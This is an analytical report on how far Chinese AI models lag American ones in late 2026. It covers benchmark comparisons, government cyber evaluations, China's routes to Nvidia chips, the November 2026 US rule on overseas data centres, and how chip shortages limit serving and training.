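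CAISI's cost comparison is weaker because it left out the expensive American models, against which V4 would have looked cheapest. CAISI first ruled out American models that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token. It then compared V4 with a single model, GPT-5.4 mini, and found V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

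The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had performed about as well on a set of short hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tasks both models solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28. Depending on which comparable American model an evaluator chooses, V4 costs either about the same or about 1/45 as much.

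### Why users' votes show near parity

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%. This figure comes from a ranking based on users' votes. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. These votes determine each model's score, which predicts how often it will win, much like a chess rating.

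A percentage difference between such scores has little meaning, because the zero point is arbitrary. The leading models score around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. On the usual chess scale, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave that predicted win rate unchanged but reduce the percentage difference to 1.6%.

Still, winning 56% of votes is a small advantage, and CAISI's results suggest a much larger one. Most people ask questions that several models can answer well, so their votes often depend on tone, length or layout, whereas CAISI's hardest tasks have right answers that many models fail to find. Votes are a reasonable guide to which chatbot people will like, but they can hide a large difference on difficult work.

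### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to a matter of weeks.

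The benchmarks Moonshot selected suited its model. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long texts, and none was a demanding test of pure mathematics.

Independent results were more mixed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked K3 third on its index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the release dates of the American models just above and below it, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the index, and Chinese companies have concentrated on these skills.

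Using the first benchmark results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch AI's scale. That put K3 between American models released in February and March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The 90% confidence interval is 153.9 to 158.2, so the lag could be noticeably shorter or longer. K3 did particularly badly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. But it matched Fable 5 at writing efficient low-level programs for GPUs, which is a useful skill for a company that is short of chips.

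A week after the announcement, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint government test of K3. The test was preliminary and covered only hacking, so it doesn't measure how far K3 lags overall. The institutes used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The benchmark contains 41 flaws from the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the institutes did not name. K3 still did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and set a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

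AISI's broader hacking tests do allow an estimate of the lag. Before K3's parameters were available, AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, that a model has to break into step by step. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

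In July, AISI did not know whether open models would soon match the large improvements in hacking that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so within months, at least on the ranges. Moonshot released the model in October and its parameters in November. On three new ranges with stronger defences, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which puts the lag at about four months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

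K3.1 Pro uses the same underlying model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score on a test like ExploitBench would therefore no longer show what Moonshot can build.

American models have also improved, and the leading public ones now include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index, and that on another index it reached the level of an American model within 93 days. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company claims it performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

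### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average, 2023–2025 | About 5 months (K3, July 2026) | Shorter than the average |
| CAISI's overall tests | About 8 months (V4 Pro, April 2026) | About 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | Shrinking, but based on two models |
| AISI's hacking tests | 6–10 months (releases of January–September 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) | Shrank, then broadly steady to December |
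| Artificial Analysis's index | About 3 months (trend to July 2026) | 1.2–1.6 months (K3, July 2026) | Shrinking until July, unclear since |

The figure for K3 on Epoch AI's index is scaling01's calculation. AISI compares open models with closed ones, but the open models in its 2026 tests were Chinese. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

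These measures lead to opposite projections. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never caught up on Epoch AI's scale. Z.ai's models were gaining about 16 points a year and Moonshot's about 14, roughly the same as OpenAI's, but Anthropic's were gaining at least 18. The Chinese companies have improved fastest on the kinds of tasks that Artificial Analysis weights most heavily. Both projections assume that recent trends will continue, and a single strong release could change either.

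The most pessimistic recent figure is a forecast from late November, when Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would return the lag to roughly what CAISI measured in April. It is plausible if Chinese releases slow down. If the best Chinese model starts five months behind and no Chinese company improves on it for another four, the lag reaches nine months. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship is late and that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major models to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. However, a delay at one company matters less when several take turns releasing the best Chinese model.

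All these estimates cover only models that the evaluators could test. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released or offer only to selected customers. These models have little effect on the usual measure of the lag, which is based on when an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese one. For example, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. But other American models reached K3's level at about the same time, so including Mythos Preview barely changes K3's lag.

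The delay between finishing a model and releasing it matters more. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after employees first used it. If American companies typically held models back for six weeks and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a lag of five months between releases would mean a lag of six and a half months between finished models. The correction may be smaller, since Chinese companies also need time to test their models. Scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

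How long China will need to reach the current American level depends most on unreleased models. Using the overall Chinese trend, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave dates in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement. K3.1 Pro reached the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges sooner than that, but only in one kind of hacking. Any stronger model that an American company keeps to itself lengthens the time China needs to catch up, and outsiders cannot measure by how much.

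## How do Chinese developers use chips that China cannot make?

Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia sold many of these chips to China legally, smugglers brought in others, and developers rent more from foreign data centres over the internet. Even Huawei's chips have depended on processors that TSMC made in Taiwan. With these foreign supplies, the leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the computing power of their American rivals, even though Huawei makes only 4% as much as Nvidia. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China, and the United States began to require licences for the rentals.

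### Licensed imports: the H20 and the H200

The H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, only 15% of the H100's speed. But it reads memory slightly faster than the H100, so it is weak for training and fairly good for decode. If the million or so Nvidia chips that China received legally in 2024 were all H20s, they had the combined peak speed of only 150,000 H100s.

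The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed that decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing security risks.

The H200 is much more valuable to Chinese developers than the H20. Its peak speed is nearly seven times that of the H20 and the same as the H100's, and it has more and faster memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) analysed the effects of exporting the H200 at different volumes. Shortly afterwards, in December 2025, Semafor reported that the Commerce Department would allow the exports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, put the change into effect in January with its *Revision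 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The policy capped sales of a chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

TIME cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that this could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 H200s, which it thought was more than double the number of chips Chinese manufacturers would make in 2026. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone would make 1.5 million chips, but these are weaker, and all of them together would have about as much computing power as 890,000 H200s.

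Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff, before going on to China.

Beijing then held up the trade. In mid-July, the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By early November,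 about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

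At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. That fits the reports of about 10,000 each for several companies, but not a stock of 600,000 in Hong Kong, which would be worth $18 billion. Almost none of those chips could have arrived before mid-July if Kessler was right. The Hong Kong figure came from two unnamed people and is hard to believe unless Nvidia recorded most of the sales in another country or after October.

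Jensen Huang, whose lobbying had helped open the H200 trade, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on the 23rd. China's state-backed *Global Times* warned readers not to take this as a sign that Washington would relax its restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). Huang was due to testify on export controls before a Senate committee on 3 December, and the Democrats' Senate leader had promised to investigate Nvidia once his party took control of Congress in January. At the start of December, the US still allowed licensed H200 sales, but Beijing was blocking most imports and Nvidia had not announced plans to resume shipping.

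### Chips made abroad for Chinese designers

A Chinese company can also design a chip and pay a foreign factory to make it. Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, enough for up to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That maximum is about a third more than Huawei's entire output in 2026 and nearly eight times the combined peak speed of a million H20s.

Other Chinese designers may still use foreign factories for chips below the American limits. But the factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the US government has not approved the designer, the remaining options now depend on where the designer and its parent company are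 based.

### Smuggled chips

The scale of smuggling is especially uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks smugglers have probably brought in tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. That is few compared with legal sales, but smugglers can supply Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the company may not sell to China. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has roughly two and a half times the peak speed of an H100 at 8-bit precision. At that precision, 50,000 B300s would match the combined peak speed of more than 800,000 H20s.

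Renting became the more popular way to get Blackwell chips after the United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, according to *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information.

### Renting chips in other countries

A developer in Beijing can send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the finished parameters. The chips never enter China, so controls on shipping them to China did not prevent this. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

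*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent. That is ten times what Huawei will make in 2026, although customers all over the world compete for them. American chip suppliers sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting capacity set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million.

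Chinese developers use only a small part of this supply, but Pilz and Khan estimate that about a third of the computing power available to them is abroad. Their study was published in December 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

### How a forecast for 2026 turned out

A forecast published in The Substrate estimated how much computing power China would acquire in 2026 through legal imports, its own factories and illegal routes. Its central figure was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure would be between 150,000 and 600,000. That would be enough to simultaneously train about six models on the scale of Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. In the forecast, about 60% of the computing power would come from legally imported H200s and 25% from Huawei chips made in China. Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally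 abroad would supply the rest.

The table compares this with later evidence, counting one B300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents. One of the two later estimates for Huawei comes from IFP, as cited by David Feith in a Hudson Institute piece.

| Source of chips | Forecast for 2026 (B300-equivalents) | Later evidence (B300-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | About 32,000 sold in the quarter to 25 October |
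| Huawei's production in China | 80,000 | 62,000–160,000 (IFP) or about 350,000 (Epoch AI) |
| Smuggling and illegal production abroad | 48,000 | No firm figure |
| Total | 320,000 | |

H200 imports fell far short of the forecast because the US and Chinese governments both obstructed them. If Beijing admitted all 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, they would add 240,000 B300-equivalents and raise imports well above the forecast.

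Huawei may have made up the difference. The forecast assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei's production, but the company has since turned to slower memory for half of its chips. With Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei and the forecast's figure for illegal sources, China would acquire about 430,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, a third more than the central forecast. Some of that gap may come from Huawei's remaining TSMC dies, which Epoch AI counts in Huawei's output and the forecast may have counted as illegal production abroad. With IFP's estimate for Huawei instead, the total would be only 140,000 to 240,000.

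The forecast was that Chinese companies would get more than twice as much computing power from H200s as from Huawei chips, but they got considerably more from Huawei chips than from H200s.

### Why the published ratios differ

Published estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from about 3:1 to more than 40:1, mostly because they count different things.

| American to Chinese ratio | What it compares |
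|---|---|
| 25 to 1 | Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei will make in 2026 |
| 11 to 1 | Computing power of the chips located in each country |
| 10 to 1 | Average computing power available to each country's five largest AI developers |
| 8 to 1 | Computing power by the nationality of its users |
| 3 to 1 | Number of AI chips in each country at the end of 2025 |

The 25-to-1 ratio compares only one year's production by one company on each side. China already has several years of chips imported from Nvidia, and many of Nvidia's chips go to countries other than the United States. Both facts make the ratio smaller when chips are counted by location.

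The United States has 11 times as much computing power as China when chips are counted by location, but eight times as much when they are counted by who uses them. Rentals account for most of the difference. Suppose the chips in China provide one unit of computing power and those in the United States provide 11. If a third of the computing power Chinese users can access is abroad, they have 1.5 units in total. At a ratio of eight to one, American users would have 12 units, one more than is located in the United States. This is plausible because American companies also run data centres in other countries.

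The ten-to-one ratio comes from Pilz and Khan, who estimate that the five largest American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents each and the five largest Chinese developers 130,000. Their 80% interval for the ratio runs from six to 18, so the difference between ten and eight or 11 may not be meaningful. Computing power also varies widely between companies. ByteDance has far more than DeepSeek, so the average of 130,000 is a poor guide to what either can use.

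The three-to-one ratio is the CSIS projection from the first section, which counts all chips as equal. China's total includes 1.9 million Nvidia chips other than A800s and H800s. If those were all H20s, their combined peak speed was equal to that of fewer than 300,000 H100s.

IFP's production estimates give a much larger ratio than Epoch AI's. Feith quotes 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. The ratio is larger because IFP's estimate for Huawei is low. Even the top of its range is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. IFP's broader count of American production does not explain the difference, since its total for the whole country is lower than Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia alone.

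The ratios of eight to one and ten to one are the most useful for comparing what developers can train or run, because they include imports and rentals. The 25-to-one ratio is a better guide to what would happen if China had to rely on its own chips.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

BIS released a rule in mid-November 2026 that took effect on the 19th. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the rule would stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by using computers in third countries. The law firm Wiley called the rule long-awaited in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), but some Chinese researchers called it a bolt from the blue, according to Parekh.

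The main provision applies worldwide. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

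BIS requires a licence above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or a little over 200 B300s. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes, so the H100's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100, so their combined TPP was about 2.7 times the new limit.

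Splitting the work between several sites does not necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS counts data centres that share work and data as a single system. The rule also applies when an operator that bought its chips for other customers later starts serving Chinese ones, even if the operator took no part in the original export. It also covers American chips in servers made by non-American companies.

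A second provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, but they still need a licence to provide Chinese customers with more computing power than the limit.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that don't will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to operators that want to keep buying Nvidia chips, but less so to those that already have all they need. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so it could still change the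 limit or how it adds data centres together.

On 23 November the US government also put two companies in Singapore on its trade blacklist, as AsiaOne reported. One was Megaspeed, a cloud computing company, and the other was a subsidiary of Alibaba.

### Who is most exposed

Moonshot seems to be in the most difficult position. It got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and they were vital to training Kimi K3, according to Parekh. It has already given up a planned $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

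ByteDance has more alternatives, since it has several Chinese chip suppliers and American approval to buy H200s. The new rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos to show on TikTok. That may protect some of ByteDance's foreign computing, but probably not the training of its language models. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek is reportedly ordering would have a combined peak speed equal to only about 32,000 B300s, and Huawei may not be able to deliver them soon.

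By a rough calculation, if the five largest Chinese companies lost the third of their computing power that is abroad and could not replace it, their average would fall from 130,000 to about 87,000 B300-equivalents, and the American lead would grow from about ten to one to about 16 to one. The loss should be smaller if BIS grants some licences. Some companies may also rent through proxies, which Parekh lists among their remaining options.

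Replacing all of that foreign computing power would take about 540,000 H200s. If reports from Hong Kong are right, slightly more than that are already in storage there, waiting for Beijing's approval.

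## What does a shortage of chips limit when the models are good?

A shortage of chips limits how many people can use a good model, how fast it answers them and how soon its developer can train the next one. These limits are hard to judge from the quality of the current model. Moonshot found enough chips to train Kimi K3 but had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after announcing the model.

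### Why serving can take more chips than training

After training, a model still needs computing power for as long as it has users. Serving takes two operations per token for each parameter in use, and training takes six, so serving three tokens takes as much arithmetic as training on one.

A company that gains users has fewer chips left for experiments unless it can get more. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens on an average of 1,814 H800 chips, according to DeepSeek figures reposted by the cloud company Atlas Cloud. That is about 43,500 chip-hours a day. V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and serving users at that rate would use as many in 64 days. At night, when fewer people used its models, DeepSeek moved chips to research and training.

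Each user also now needs more tokens. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 500-token answer, it produces 21 times as much text as the answer alone. Agents use even more, because they repeatedly reread their instructions, files and earlier results. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between many companies' models. Most of what the agents read was text they had already processed. With a KV cache, a chip doesn't have to process that text again, but the cache takes up memory, the component that Chinese chipmakers find hardest to get.

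### How many chips a million agents need

Suppose a million agents are running at once on DeepSeek's R1, and each needs 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that one H200 can produce a total of 982 tokens a second when each user gets 50, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. That is enough for about 20 agents, so a million would need 1,000,000 × 50 / 982, or about 51,000 chips. The table adds results from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*.

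| Chip | Tokens a second per chip | Agents per chip | Chips for a million agents | Cost of one agent for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1,779 | 36 | 28,000 | $0.06 |
| H200 | 982 | 20 | 51,000 | $0.06 |
| H100 | 74 | 1.5 | 674,000 | $0.79 |

This estimate assumes that the measured speeds count only the tokens the model writes, and that the agents never pause. Agents that spent half their time waiting for other software would need about half as many chips. Agents that had to reread much longer texts would need more, because fewer of their caches would fit on each chip. K3 applies 2.8 times as many parameters to each token as R1, so by simple proportion a million K3 agents would need more than 140,000 H200s. Several Chinese internet companies have each reportedly received about 10,000 H200s, enough for each company to run about 70,000 K3 agents.

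The H100 does badly even though it has the same peak speed as the H200. Memory is one likely reason. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, but R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, so the operator has to spread the model over two servers with slower links between them. SemiAnalysis also ran its H100 tests in one week in February 2026, and better software might have improved the result.

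DeepSeek did far better with similar chips. Its figures imply that each H800 generated about 51 answers at once, though at only 20 to 22 tokens a second each. At that rate, about 20,000 H800s could serve a million users at once. Some of the difference is good engineering, but generating answers more slowly also lets each chip serve more people at the same time. A company short of chips can therefore serve more customers by making them wait longer.

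Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Li and Bye (2026) write in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that agents at that scale could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. If Huawei's chips could support 5% as many agents, roughly the ratio of Huawei's memory bandwidth to Nvidia's this year, they would run between two and nine million on leading models.

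Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so Chinese companies can do more each year with the chips they have. But American companies benefit too, and part of that fall comes from chips that China cannot easily buy. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running agents grew faster than 8-bit computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. To the extent that Nvidia's newest systems produced the difference, comparisons of peak speed understate China's disadvantage in running agents.

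### What happened when Kimi K3 came out

On Sunday 19 July 2026, Moonshot stopped selling new Kimi subscriptions. The company said that demand over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limits of its capacity and "our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). The pause applied to new retail customers, and Moonshot said it would devote all its existing computing power to current subscribers (Caixin, 2026, *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)*). It planned to reopen sales in batches as it added capacity, but said the next day that it had no date for doing so. Coding agents keep chips busy for much longer than ordinary chats, and Moonshot also decided to sell its coding tool separately from its chatbot so that it could match computing power more closely to each customer's use.

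Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. This would be expected if its developer had too few chips for the number of users, though K3's size may also slow it down.

It is less clear that export controls caused the shortage. In AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Moonshot did not have enough chips for the surge in demand, but thought the main reason was probably that it had not foreseen how popular K3 would be. An American company that misjudges demand, however, can rent more of Nvidia's newest chips at home without an export licence.

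Other shortages in 2026 suggest a lasting problem. In January, Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their previous level because its GLM-4.7 model had attracted more users than the company could serve. In April, developers trying to use models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai ran into overloaded services.

These companies have plenty of customers. In the week K3 came out, the five most-used models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026), which attributes their popularity abroad to low prices. The American delivery company DoorDash, for example, was moving simpler work to Kimi. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so its rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. A company that attracts customers with low prices needs a lot of computing power for each dollar it earns, which makes a shortage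 of chips especially difficult.

### Why the next models are late

Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who told Reuters that tougher safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, from the Taiwanese news site yam News (2026), adds that new American limits on overseas computing could delay this until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Those limits took effect only on 19 November, so they can hardly explain why Z.ai was late initially. Z.ai has also switched on part of a data centre of its own that uses Chinese chips.

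Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, a major model every six months. If it lost all its overseas computing power, the interval could grow to a year or more, and K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. Reuters' sources did not think Moonshot could find enough computing power in China to replace what it lost. The company has been renting more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

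If Moonshot trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the run took roughly 6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion, or 2 × 10^25, operations. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek reached when training V3, 8,000 H100s would take three months to do this. About 760 H100s, the most that one foreign data centre may now provide to Chinese customers without a licence, would take more than two and a half years.

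Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that all these forecasts come from unnamed insiders. Moonshot's worst case also assumes that it gets no licences and finds no other foreign supplier. A longer wait for K4 would not mean a year without progress. K3.1 Pro shows how much Moonshot can gain from further reinforcement learning on an existing model, and Z.ai has released GLM-5.4 in the meantime.

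The chip shortage is also only part of the explanation for the delays. As OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's instead. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, and linked more than 23 million of them to Moonshot. At 2,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would be 400 billion tokens, which is a little over 1% of V4's training text but a very large collection of worked examples. Moonshot had denied in July that K3 owed its performance to distillation. If the new safeguards are slowing these companies as much as the sources suggest, the delays are a poor measure of the chip rules' own effect.

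### How open weights put foreign chips to work

A developer without enough chips can publish its model and let other companies serve it. When Moonshot paused subscriptions, it was already planning to release K3's parameters by 27 July. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, said in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the release would "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Chan thinks the shortage makes open weights more attractive to Chinese companies but doesn't fully explain their preference.

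Much of that capacity consists of American chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Nvidia provides tools to help customers run Chinese models on its hardware. Bresnick and two co-authors see a contradiction in American policy, which promotes exports of both American chips and American models, because the chips also help Chinese models spread. The November rule does little about this, since it restricts the computing power that data centres provide to Chinese companies. An American company that downloads K3 and runs it for American customers is not providing computing power to a Chinese company.

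Moonshot can still earn money when other companies host its models. It requires companies that serve K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it. It can also keep selling its own service, but customers who choose another host don't pay it directly.

Open weights therefore relieve the shortage more for foreign users than for the developer. They free some of the chips Moonshot would otherwise need for serving, but Moonshot cannot use the host's chips to train K4. They also help less inside China, where models increasingly run on domestic chips that Chinese factories cannot make enough of. Some foreign customers may also avoid these models. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose training data and history they cannot examine.

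### What the Chinese military asks for

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Another unit wanted a server with Nvidia H20s for simulations. A third asked for time on a supercomputer whose operator could supply Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

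Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA does not need American chips and could not rely on them for security reasons. The documents show that some units requested them anyway, but not whether those units received them. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses. Many of the documents require Chinese technology, which fits Huang's argument better.

The PLA also benefits from American chips by adopting models that Chinese companies trained on them. DeepSeek's name appears in requests for systems to translate documents, analyse flight paths, control groups of unmanned vehicles and produce propaganda. A unit in Anhui Province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack".

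Military uses of AI differ greatly in how much computing power they need. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) lists combining data from many sensors, training and running language models, and helping commanders make decisions among the tasks that require advanced chips. Several other applications, especially in computer vision, do not necessarily need them. For example, a drone can recognise vehicles with a small model trained for that purpose. Bresnick therefore expects stricter controls to hinder some of the PLA's plans without threatening all of them.

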